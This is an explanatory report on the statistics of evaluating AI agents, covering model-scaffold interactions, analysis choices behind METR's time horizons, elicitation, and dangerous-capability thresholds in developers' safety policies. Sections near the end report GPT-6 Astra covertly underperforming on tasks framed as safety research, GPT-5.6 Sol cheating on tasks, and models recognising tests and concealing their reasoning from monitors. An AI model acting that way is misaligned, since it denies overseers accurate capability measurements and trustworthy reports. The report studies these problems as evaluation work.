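The two abilities add up, so replacing model B with model A changes the log-odds of success by θ_A − θ_B in every scaffold. The lead in percentage points can still vary. A difference of 0.5 in log-odds equals about 12 points when scores are near 50%, but only about 3 when they are near 94%. The formula keeps the models in the same order in every scaffold, so an evaluator who uses it has assumed that the ranking is stable and can't use the fit to prove it.

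Ge and colleagues checked their estimates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose developers ran every model in the same scaffold, Terminus 2. They compared each model's ability in Terminus 2 alone with its θₘ from the whole leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.974. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average model appeared in only three scaffolds, one of which was Terminus 2, so the same runs went into both estimates. Ge and colleagues say that the small number of scaffolds per model may explain the high correlation. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which tends to raise a correlation. Even a correlation of 0.974 leaves scatter equal to about 23% of the spread between models, enough for models of similar ability to swap ranks.

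In a harder test, the formula predicted results for models and scaffolds that did not appear together in the data used to fit it. Given a random success and a random failure, it assigned the success the higher probability 93% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 85% and 84% for a simple guess based on how often other agents had solved the task. The additive formula is therefore useful for predicting results, but much of its accuracy comes from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones and strong agents from weak ones, and a few reversals among the best models would hardly affect that accuracy.

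The data also offer few chances to see how model and scaffold interact. Across the four benchmarks that Ge and colleagues combined, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once. When a scaffold has run with only one model, any special fit between them becomes part of θₛ. Claude Code's ability estimate was low (−0.713), partly because Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. But on CORE-Bench Hard, the same model scored 36 points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. A scaffold's ability on one benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will do on another.

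Allowing for interaction means adding a term for each pair:

P = σ(θₘ + θₛ + γₘₛ − βⱼ).

A's lead in scaffold s is then (θ_A − θ_B) + (γ_As − γ_Bs), where the first part is A's average lead and the second is the interaction. B overtakes A if the interaction is negative and larger in magnitude than A's average lead. In the invented grid, A's average lead is about 0.09 in log-odds, so the additive formula would put A roughly 2 points ahead in all three scaffolds. But the interaction is about −0.21 in scaffold 3, so B is 3 points ahead there.

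Ge and colleagues warn that the additive assumption may stop holding as developers train more models alongside their own scaffolds. Starace tested for interaction on GAIA and found that the scaffold's effect differed significantly between models, however he treated the faulty runs. The scaffolds had different tools, which may explain some of this. The same test requires at least two models, each run in at least two shared scaffolds, with enough tasks or repeats to separate a real interaction from noise. The September launch scores can't be used for this because each announcement reported a new model in a single set-up, so θₘ, θₛ and γₘₛ can't be separated.

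## A worked case: analysis choices behind METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task at which an agent built on that model should succeed half the time. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human needs, and agents usually finish much faster. METR also publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can try other analysis choices without paying for new runs.

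### How METR calculates a horizon

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. METR had no usable times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*).

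According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first choose a scaffold for the model on a small separate set of tasks, so different models may run in different scaffolds. They then make six independent attempts at each task in the main suite. The last step is to fit a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a human time t:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

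Here h is the 50% horizon, because P is 1/2 when t = h. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent solves 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall by a factor of 16 when the tasks become 16 times longer, so β = 1. The curve crosses 50% midway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(0.5 × 8) = 2 hours. The 80% horizon is a quarter of that, 30 minutes.

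A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can differ widely from it. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The current values

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* copied the values and 95% intervals from METR's data file in October 2026. In hours, they are:

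| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 0.8 | 0.4–1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 1.1 | 0.5–2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 1.2 | 0.5–2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 | 3.9–11.6 | 1.5 | 0.9–2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 | 3.1–12.8 | 0.9 | 0.4–1.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 | 8.5–55.1 | 3.1 | 1.6–6.7 |

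METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person that long, and the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to twice the length of the longest task. The suite can show that Opus 4.6's time horizon is well above two hours, but it can hardly set an upper limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it had become really hard to tell capability levels apart in this range.

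METR has since added longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

### The March 2026 note as a multiverse

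In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting and published a note on how much other analysis choices matter. The note changes most of the choices one at a time:

| Choice | Alternative | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on steep curves | Remove it (the correction) | Down by up to 20% for recent models | Generally up |
| Shape of the curve | 11 other ways to fit it | Down by up to 35% for recent models | Up by up to 100% |
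| Public tasks | Drop all 34 | Mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |
| Longest tasks | Cap human times at 8 hours | Down 10–15% for recent models | Little change |
| Noise in human times | Estimate and remove its effect | Down about 30% for the best models, but anything from 0 to 60% is plausible | Up about 20%, plausibly 0 to 50% |
| Weight of similar tasks | Count every task equally | Under 10% | Under 10% |
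| Very short tasks | Drop all 66 in one collection | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Only the first row concerns an error. The software had been penalising large values of β, which made every curve too flat. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models got horizons that were too long. Correcting this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. Nobody defends the old penalty, so it doesn't belong in a multiverse, but most of the other alternatives do.

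The shape of the curve matters because a few failures on easy tasks can change the estimate for hard ones. If a hypothetical agent solves 60% of 4-hour tasks and 99% of one-minute tasks, a curve through both points gives a 50% horizon of 6.8 hours and an 80% horizon of 67 minutes. If the agent is worse at the one-minute tasks, solving only 90% of them, its 80% horizon falls to 12 minutes, but its 50% horizon, the headline number, doubles to 13.8 hours.

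METR found the same effect in real data. When it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. Some alternative fits allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another, which gives all models the same β, predicted held-out task families best and puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours.

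The noise correction accounts for the wide variation in human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in noisy data tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the suite. METR added more noise to the times in simulations, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The extrapolation is long, and adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

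METR also combined some of these choices, but only for Opus 4.6. It applied the noise correction to five curve fits, with and without the public tasks. One fit sometimes failed to cross 50%, so METR gives no 50% horizon for it. The other four gave eight values between 5 hours 9 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. All eight are at least a third below the published estimate of 12 hours, and two are slightly below the bottom of that estimate's interval.

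METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally keep estimates within the confidence intervals and that the selection of tasks matters more. The first point is only weakly reassuring, because almost any estimate would fit in an interval from 5 to 61 hours. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the choice of curve, because METR computes it by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, then fitting the same kind of curve each time. Most of the alternative choices lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and a shift in one direction matters even when it is smaller than the sampling error.

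Nguyen and Fithian also found exceptions when they reanalysed 26 models, letting task difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve shared by all the models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI. Both versions of their analysis predicted better than the shared-β fit on all 12 measures. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's intervals. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

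The evidence for METR's second point, about tasks, is stronger. Resampling the tasks often moves a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Removing public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a few tasks in RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. On four of these tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0–50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

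Changing the type of task makes a far larger difference. In an earlier METR note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. Visual computer use is a different ability, so it belongs in a separate analysis, but the gap shows how little we can infer from a horizon about work outside the suite.

### The February 2026 note on scaffolds

Outsiders often suspect that METR underestimates models by testing them in simple scaffolds. METR checked this in February 2026 by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex on its full task suite. It had already tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which some copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

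METR then resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons each time. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex was probably worse, though the difference is not significant.

METR's log checks, if anything, favoured the commercial scaffolds. METR looked for technical faults on tasks where those scaffolds had done much worse than METR's own, and re-scored correct answers that the grader had rejected over spaces or line breaks. It also suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the preliminary time horizon.

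This is good evidence against a large hidden advantage, but it covers only two models, and the test could have missed moderate differences. It also helps explain the CORE-Bench result, where Opus 4.5 scored 36 percentage points higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. On METR's tasks, it did about as well in plain ReAct as in Claude Code. That makes it a little more likely that CORE-Agent limited Opus 4.5's performance, and less likely that the model needs Claude Code to do well.

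The results may be weak partly because people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present to reply.

### Four growth curves

METR plots the horizons against release dates to estimate how fast they are growing. An outside Bayesian reanalysis, with data up to GPT-5.2, tested four growth curves. One was a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, allowed growth to speed up, and the fourth levelled off.

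All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, and their average squared errors were nearly identical, at 0.067. But their forecasts differ widely. The levelling-off curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually exceed any horizon. For a horizon of 125 years at 80% reliability, an equal mix of the two accelerating curves gives an average date of about April 2031, and steady exponential growth gives a date about 1.7 years later.

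A METR researcher replied in the comments that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. A longer record should make the shapes easier to tell apart, but when the reanalysis added the older models, the scores differed by only about three points. The trend also had a bend that no single smooth curve fit well.

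The exchange also showed that the 80% horizon is ambiguous. It could refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. Random tasks include some very hard ones, which lower the success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis estimated a horizon of 21 minutes under the first definition and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR's original estimate was 15 minutes.

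The METR researcher thought METR's method was closer to the second definition. A statistician who works with METR had used that definition in a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimated, which the reanalysis treated like tasks with measured times. By his rough count, only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured times.

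### Level, order and trend

The horizon of a single model is the least robust result. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide horizons by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%, whereas METR's noise correction lowers them.

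How the evaluator scores cheating can matter even more. Metavert reports METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Few people would defend the last rule, but even the first two give estimates that differ by a factor of about six. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

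The order of two close models isn't much more reliable. Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% reliability but behind it at 80%. METR's earlier note explains that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for all of them. Even so, the note says there is little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. To test the order properly, an evaluator should resample the same tasks for both models and recalculate the gap each time.

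Analysis choices affect the long-run trend least. If a choice multiplies every horizon by the same factor, all the points on a logarithmic plot move up or down together and the slope stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

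The choice of period matters more. METR's earlier note gives a doubling time of six to seven months for the long-run trend, while METR's fit to models since 2023 gives 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. Agents would reach it in mid-2027 at 129 days per doubling, or in early 2028 at six and a half months. Starting instead from the 7 hours 11 minutes that Opus 4.6 gets on private tasks would delay the earlier date by only about three months.

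GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September, allows a rough check. At the faster rate, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to just under 40 hours by then, which agrees with the reported working week. At the slower rate, it would have grown to about 25 hours, but the uncertainty in the starting point is large enough to cover both.

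## Using a multiverse to judge a dangerous-capability threshold

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on the tasks in the invented grid. Model A's median over the 12 set-ups is 46.5%, but three set-ups reach at least 50%, and the best scores 55%. A median below the threshold doesn't show that the model is safe, because anyone who can build the best set-up can get a score above the threshold.

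Let T be the threshold, C the set-ups the evaluator tested, and U all the set-ups that a capable user could build. The model has the capability if its best score over U is at least T. Since C is only a part of U,

max s(A, c) over C ≤ max s(A, c) over U.

As with any claim about a best score, one credible specification that scores above T is enough to show the capability. Specifications that score below T don't rule it out, however many there are. The median is the wrong summary here because it describes a typical set-up, which an attacker doesn't have to use.

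The specification does have to be credible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety and testing report released with the model in September, includes a test of the ability to run online influence campaigns. A variant of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but they would apply equally to a low score, so the test could not have ruled the capability out either.

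### The best of several scores is partly luck

Using the maximum creates the opposite problem. Suppose K set-ups all have the same true success rate, each measured with standard error σ, and the errors of any two set-ups have correlation ρ. On average, the highest score will exceed the true rate by about

e(K) × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where e(K) is the average maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For K = 12, e(K) is 1.63. With independent scores and a standard error of 5 pp, the bias is about 8 pp. If the true rate is 45% everywhere, the best score will be about 53% on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one set-up reaches 50%.

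The bias is smaller when the set-ups share tasks, because an easy set of tasks raises all the scores together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the bias falls to just under 6 pp. It also shrinks when the true rates differ, because a set-up that is much better will usually come first without any luck.

In the invented grid, run-to-run noise gives each score a standard error of 1.8 pp, so the bias is at most 3 pp and model A's best set-up probably clears 50% on those 100 tasks. That is less certain for other tasks of the same kind. If the chance of success varies between tasks as much as in the earlier budget example, the standard error for the broader claim is about 4.4 pp, so the set-up's score of 55% is only slightly more than one standard error above the threshold.

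The remedy is to choose the best set-up on one set of tasks, then run it unchanged on tasks not used to choose it. The second score is an unbiased estimate of that set-up's performance and needs no correction for having tried the other 11. Rerunning the set-up on the original tasks would remove any advantage from lucky runs, but not any advantage from having tuned it to those tasks.

Fresh tasks are expensive, and a retest can need many of them. If the true success rate is 55%, an evaluator needs about 470 fresh tasks, with three attempts at each, for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is above 50% (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). With only 100 tasks, the measured rate would fall below 50% by chance about one time in eight. A failed retest is therefore weak evidence that the capability is absent, especially as the evaluator may have picked the second-best set-up.

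Taking the best of several results is sometimes the right approach. If a model has a 20% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who can recognise success and try again has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts. Pass@12 is the right measure for that attacker, but it would exaggerate the danger from someone who gets only one chance or can't tell a working result from a broken one.

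### How much elicitation can add

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best possible performance. The most cited measurement of how much it can add comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). The paper's simple scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a command line, Python and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. With the best public scaffold known to use it, the same model solved 62.2%, a gap of 29 percentage points.

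This was a comparison with the top of a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds often used more compute per task and incorporated knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. Some of the 29 percentage points may therefore not carry over to other work, though an attacker could tailor a scaffold to one kind of job.

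Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026 with weak and strong elicitation. The two forecasts were 33 percentage points apart on SWE-bench Verified (54% and 87%) but only 11 points apart on Cybench (55% and 66%). They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into raising Cybench scores. A small elicitation gap can therefore mean that people have not tried hard to improve elicitation.

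Newer results don't show a steady decline in the gap. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found gaps of 6 to 20 pp with faulty runs counted as failures, though their size is uncertain because the tools were unequal. There was a 36 pp jump on CORE-Bench Hard, but Liu and Han found mostly small differences in their tests, so an evaluator has no reliable figure to assume for a new model and a new kind of task.

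### What the frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rules. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including suitable scaffolds, tools, compute and fine-tuning. This elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could do and how people are likely to use the model. Companies must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests underestimated the model's capabilities.

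OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 takes a similar approach to elicitation. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best scaffolds available, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework provides a margin by setting an alert threshold that should go off before a model reaches the critical level, and the company tries to give the model suitable scaffolding in these tests. None of the three documents specifies how many set-ups an evaluator must try before stopping.

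By contrast, the main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, contain no rule on scaffolds, elicitation effort or the size of a margin. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It commits instead to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic handles its obligations under the EU Code in a separate compliance framework.

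Earlier versions were more specific. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to keep its existing safeguards only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This required a safety margin but did not quantify it.

The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, shortly before it released Claude Mythos 5. A model now crosses this threshold, known as CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists to design and deploy such a weapon. No benchmark score corresponds directly to that definition, so even a perfect specification curve would be only part of the case.

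### What Anthropic's system cards disclose about biology

Anthropic judged that none of its three Mythos models from June, September and November 2026 crossed the CB-2 threshold. In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

According to the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran several tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards, because models that refuse dangerous requests can look less capable than they are. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions.

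For a few tests, Anthropic also states in advance what score it would consider notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the notable score was 0.80, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, where experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic had recently updated the software for the image questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56 with the older software, but 0.55 to 0.59 with the new software. A software change can therefore reverse the ranking of two models without changing whether they exceed the threshold, because every score is more than twice the expert average.

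A third test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic's "low concern" level requires success for all ten viruses with at least one method, and "high concern" requires it with every method. These levels may help track progress, but they match the danger poorly because an attacker needs only one virus and one method. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of the ten viruses. Anthropic doubts that the grading reflects whether the designs would work in a laboratory and plans to drop the test.

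These automated tests mostly concern known weapons. For CB-2, Anthropic relied more on experts, whom it asked to plan attacks with the model's help and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. Two chemists found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. Anthropic stresses that no expert had yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. A maximum is the right statistic for ruling something out, but this one comes from a small panel. The chemists' disagreement also suggests that the result depends heavily on who is using the model.

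In another exercise, five teams used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of general biologists. Anthropic agrees with its partner in the exercise, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists largely made up for their lack of expertise. This is some evidence that the model reaches the CB-2 threshold, although five teams on one harmless problem can't show much about weapons. Anthropic put more weight on the model's weak original ideas, poor judgement and errors that only an expert would catch.

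The November judgement on Mythos 5.2 followed the same pattern. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a scientific task. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had trouble with the product and its tools, which the card does not necessarily attribute to the model. A patient attacker would have more than 16 hours and could build better tools, so the low feasibility scores don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do.

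Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. He also doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic partly protects itself against a wrong answer by applying safeguards early. It restricted Mythos 5.1's help with sensitive biology even though it had judged the model below the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the 5.2 release, in which one model is available to everyone with strong biology safeguards and to approved organisations with fewer.

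### How METR got from an interval to "low risk"

METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max explains in unusual detail how it gets from a score to a decision. METR considered two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI that can acquire and keep the resources to operate without human control. It measured a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the risk from OpenAI's models would stay low for the next six months if trends held.

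METR first looked for ways in which it might have underestimated the model:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Drop 7 faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | – |
| Count cheating as success | about 3 h 50 min | up to about 10 h |
| Drop faulty tasks and count cheating | about 5 h 15 min | 2 h to 17 h 24 min |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold | under 1 h | – |
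| Best agent on each task | about 10 h | – |

The Codex result comes from a slightly different set of tasks. The last row shows a hypothetical agent that matches the best tested agent on each task. METR used it to check that the tasks could measure much longer horizons, and warned that the figure was "significantly biased upward" because taking the best result on every task favors lucky agents. METR also raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

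In the second step, METR projected the horizon forward. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the model's horizon and how fast OpenAI's models had been improving. It assumed OpenAI might have had equally capable models 60 days before the release. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR thought most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would give a result below 20 hours.

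METR then argued that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger, because agents had generally done worse in messy real work than on benchmarks and the model's 80% horizon was only about 30 minutes. This argument relies on judgement and experience, since no experiment has shown how long a horizon would be dangerous.

The conclusion also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said that it had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically, and that nobody had suppressed relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI also had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

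METR based the projection on the main analysis only. In that analysis, the projected upper bound is about 2.3 times the top of the current interval. Applying the same factor to the 17 hours 24 minutes in the fourth row would give about 40 hours, twice METR's 20-hour limit. METR had good reason to reject that row, because it counts obvious cheating as success. Dropping only the faulty tasks raises the horizon by 28%, which would bring the projected upper bound to about 17 hours. That is still below the limit but leaves little room for further error.

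Later measurements fit the projection for OpenAI. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, had a horizon of 5.7 hours on METR's updated tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 17.4 hours that spring, so a bound based on OpenAI's trend would not have held for the whole industry.

### Untried set-ups, further training and withheld effort

If the threshold in the invented grid were 60% instead of 50%, all 12 of model A's scores would fall below it. After removing run-to-run noise, the standard deviation of the scores across set-ups is about 3.9 pp. If the 12 scores were a random sample from a normal distribution, the best of 100 similar set-ups would have a true score of about 57% on average, and the best of 1,000 about 59%. A community of users could try 1,000 set-ups in a week.

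A new kind of scaffold can raise a model's score by far more than this calculation allows, as Opus 4.5's jump of 36 percentage points on CORE-Bench Hard showed. An evaluator could base the safety margin on past jumps like this one, but subtracting 36 points from a 60% threshold would lower it to 24%. Many harmless models would score above that, and the developer would have to treat them as dangerous.

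Further training can also raise a model's performance above the tested maximum. Someone with the model's weights can fine-tune it for a particular task or train away its refusals, and a developer can keep improving it after the tests. A grid of prompts, tools and scaffolds doesn't cover any of this. An evaluator can include some light fine-tuning as a run choice, but a well-funded attacker may be able to do more.

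Models may also perform below their ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research, and about 16% on matching tasks presented as capabilities work. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two framings.

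If every specification in a multiverse looks like a safety test, a model that underperforms when it recognises such tests could score too low in all of them, and their close agreement would be misleading. OpenAI found this problem by varying the framing, so evaluators should treat framing as a run choice. This works only if the model believes at least one of the framings. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was taking a METR test.

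Reading a model's reasoning gives some protection against deliberate underperformance. METR examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no sign of it. METR's automatic monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, but a model that hides its intentions may be harder to catch. Anthropic also found no deliberate underperformance when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but rated the model among its most capable at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

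### Should the result bind the decision?

The case for a binding rule is that a developer who interprets the results afterwards has many forking paths to choose from and a strong commercial interest in some of them. It can call a test saturated, question the grading or decide that the model's remaining weaknesses matter more. Each of these judgements may be reasonable, as several of Anthropic's were. But without a rule fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether the developer would have found a reason to discount the results whatever they were.

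The threshold for automated AI research leaves a lot of room for interpretation. One way to cross it is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objects, citing a METR estimate from the same month that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. If that factor measures what the policy means by pace, the estimate can't rule out a doubling. A rule fixed in advance would have specified whether to use the 1.9 estimate or the top of the range.

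GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that in the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle.

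There are also good arguments against binding rules that are unrelated to competition. A rule fixed in advance would have tied decisions to the DNA test, which Anthropic now considers a poor guide to real danger. A developer could easily satisfy a rule based on the median score by adding weak set-ups. A rule based on the maximum could be triggered by luck, and it would give the developer a reason to stop looking for higher scores.

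A multiverse can rule a dangerous capability in more readily than it can rule one out, which suggests that only a result above the threshold should bind the developer. If a set-up that the evaluator accepted as credible in advance crosses the threshold, and does so again on fresh tasks, the developer must apply the stronger safeguards. If every set-up stays below the threshold, that doesn't prove the agent is safe, so the result is only one input to the decision, alongside expert judgement, evidence about whether the agent withheld effort, and an allowance for set-ups nobody has tried.

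Such a rule would work better if someone other than the developer chose the set-ups and ran the search. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The reviewers assess the company's evidence and reasoning, but the policy does not require them to run their own tests.

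## Reporting a multiverse, and auditing someone else's

Outsiders can judge a multiverse only if they know what the evaluator planned, what ran and what the evaluator left out. All of this fits on one page. The example below reports the invented grid of 12 specifications and adds invented dates, settings, crashes and costs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | In the median set-up, model A solves more tasks of this kind than model B |
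| Result | Not established: A's median lead is 3.5 pp, but B leads with one of the three scaffolds |
| Plan | Published on 19 October 2026, before any runs on these tasks; no changes since |
| Choices varied | Three scaffolds (all that developers still maintain and that support both models); two prompts (with and without a worked example); two sets of tools (command line, with and without a file editor) |
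| Choices held fixed | Model versions; high reasoning effort, because the claim is about hard tasks; 2 million tokens per attempt, because almost no pilot run succeeded after 1 million; the benchmark's own grading script |
| Options left out | A fourth scaffold, which cut off 4% of final answers in the pilot (the limit, set in advance, was 1%) |
| Specifications | 12 planned, 12 run, each with both models |
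| Curve (A − B, pp) | Scaffold 3: −5, −4, −2, −1. Scaffolds 1 and 2: +2, +3, +4, +4, +5, +6, +7, +8 |
| Joint test | p = .30 for the median, from 10,000 swaps of the models' labels |
| Average lead for each option (pp) | Scaffolds: +5.0, +4.8, −3.0. Prompts: +3.8, +0.7. Tools: +1.8, +2.7 |
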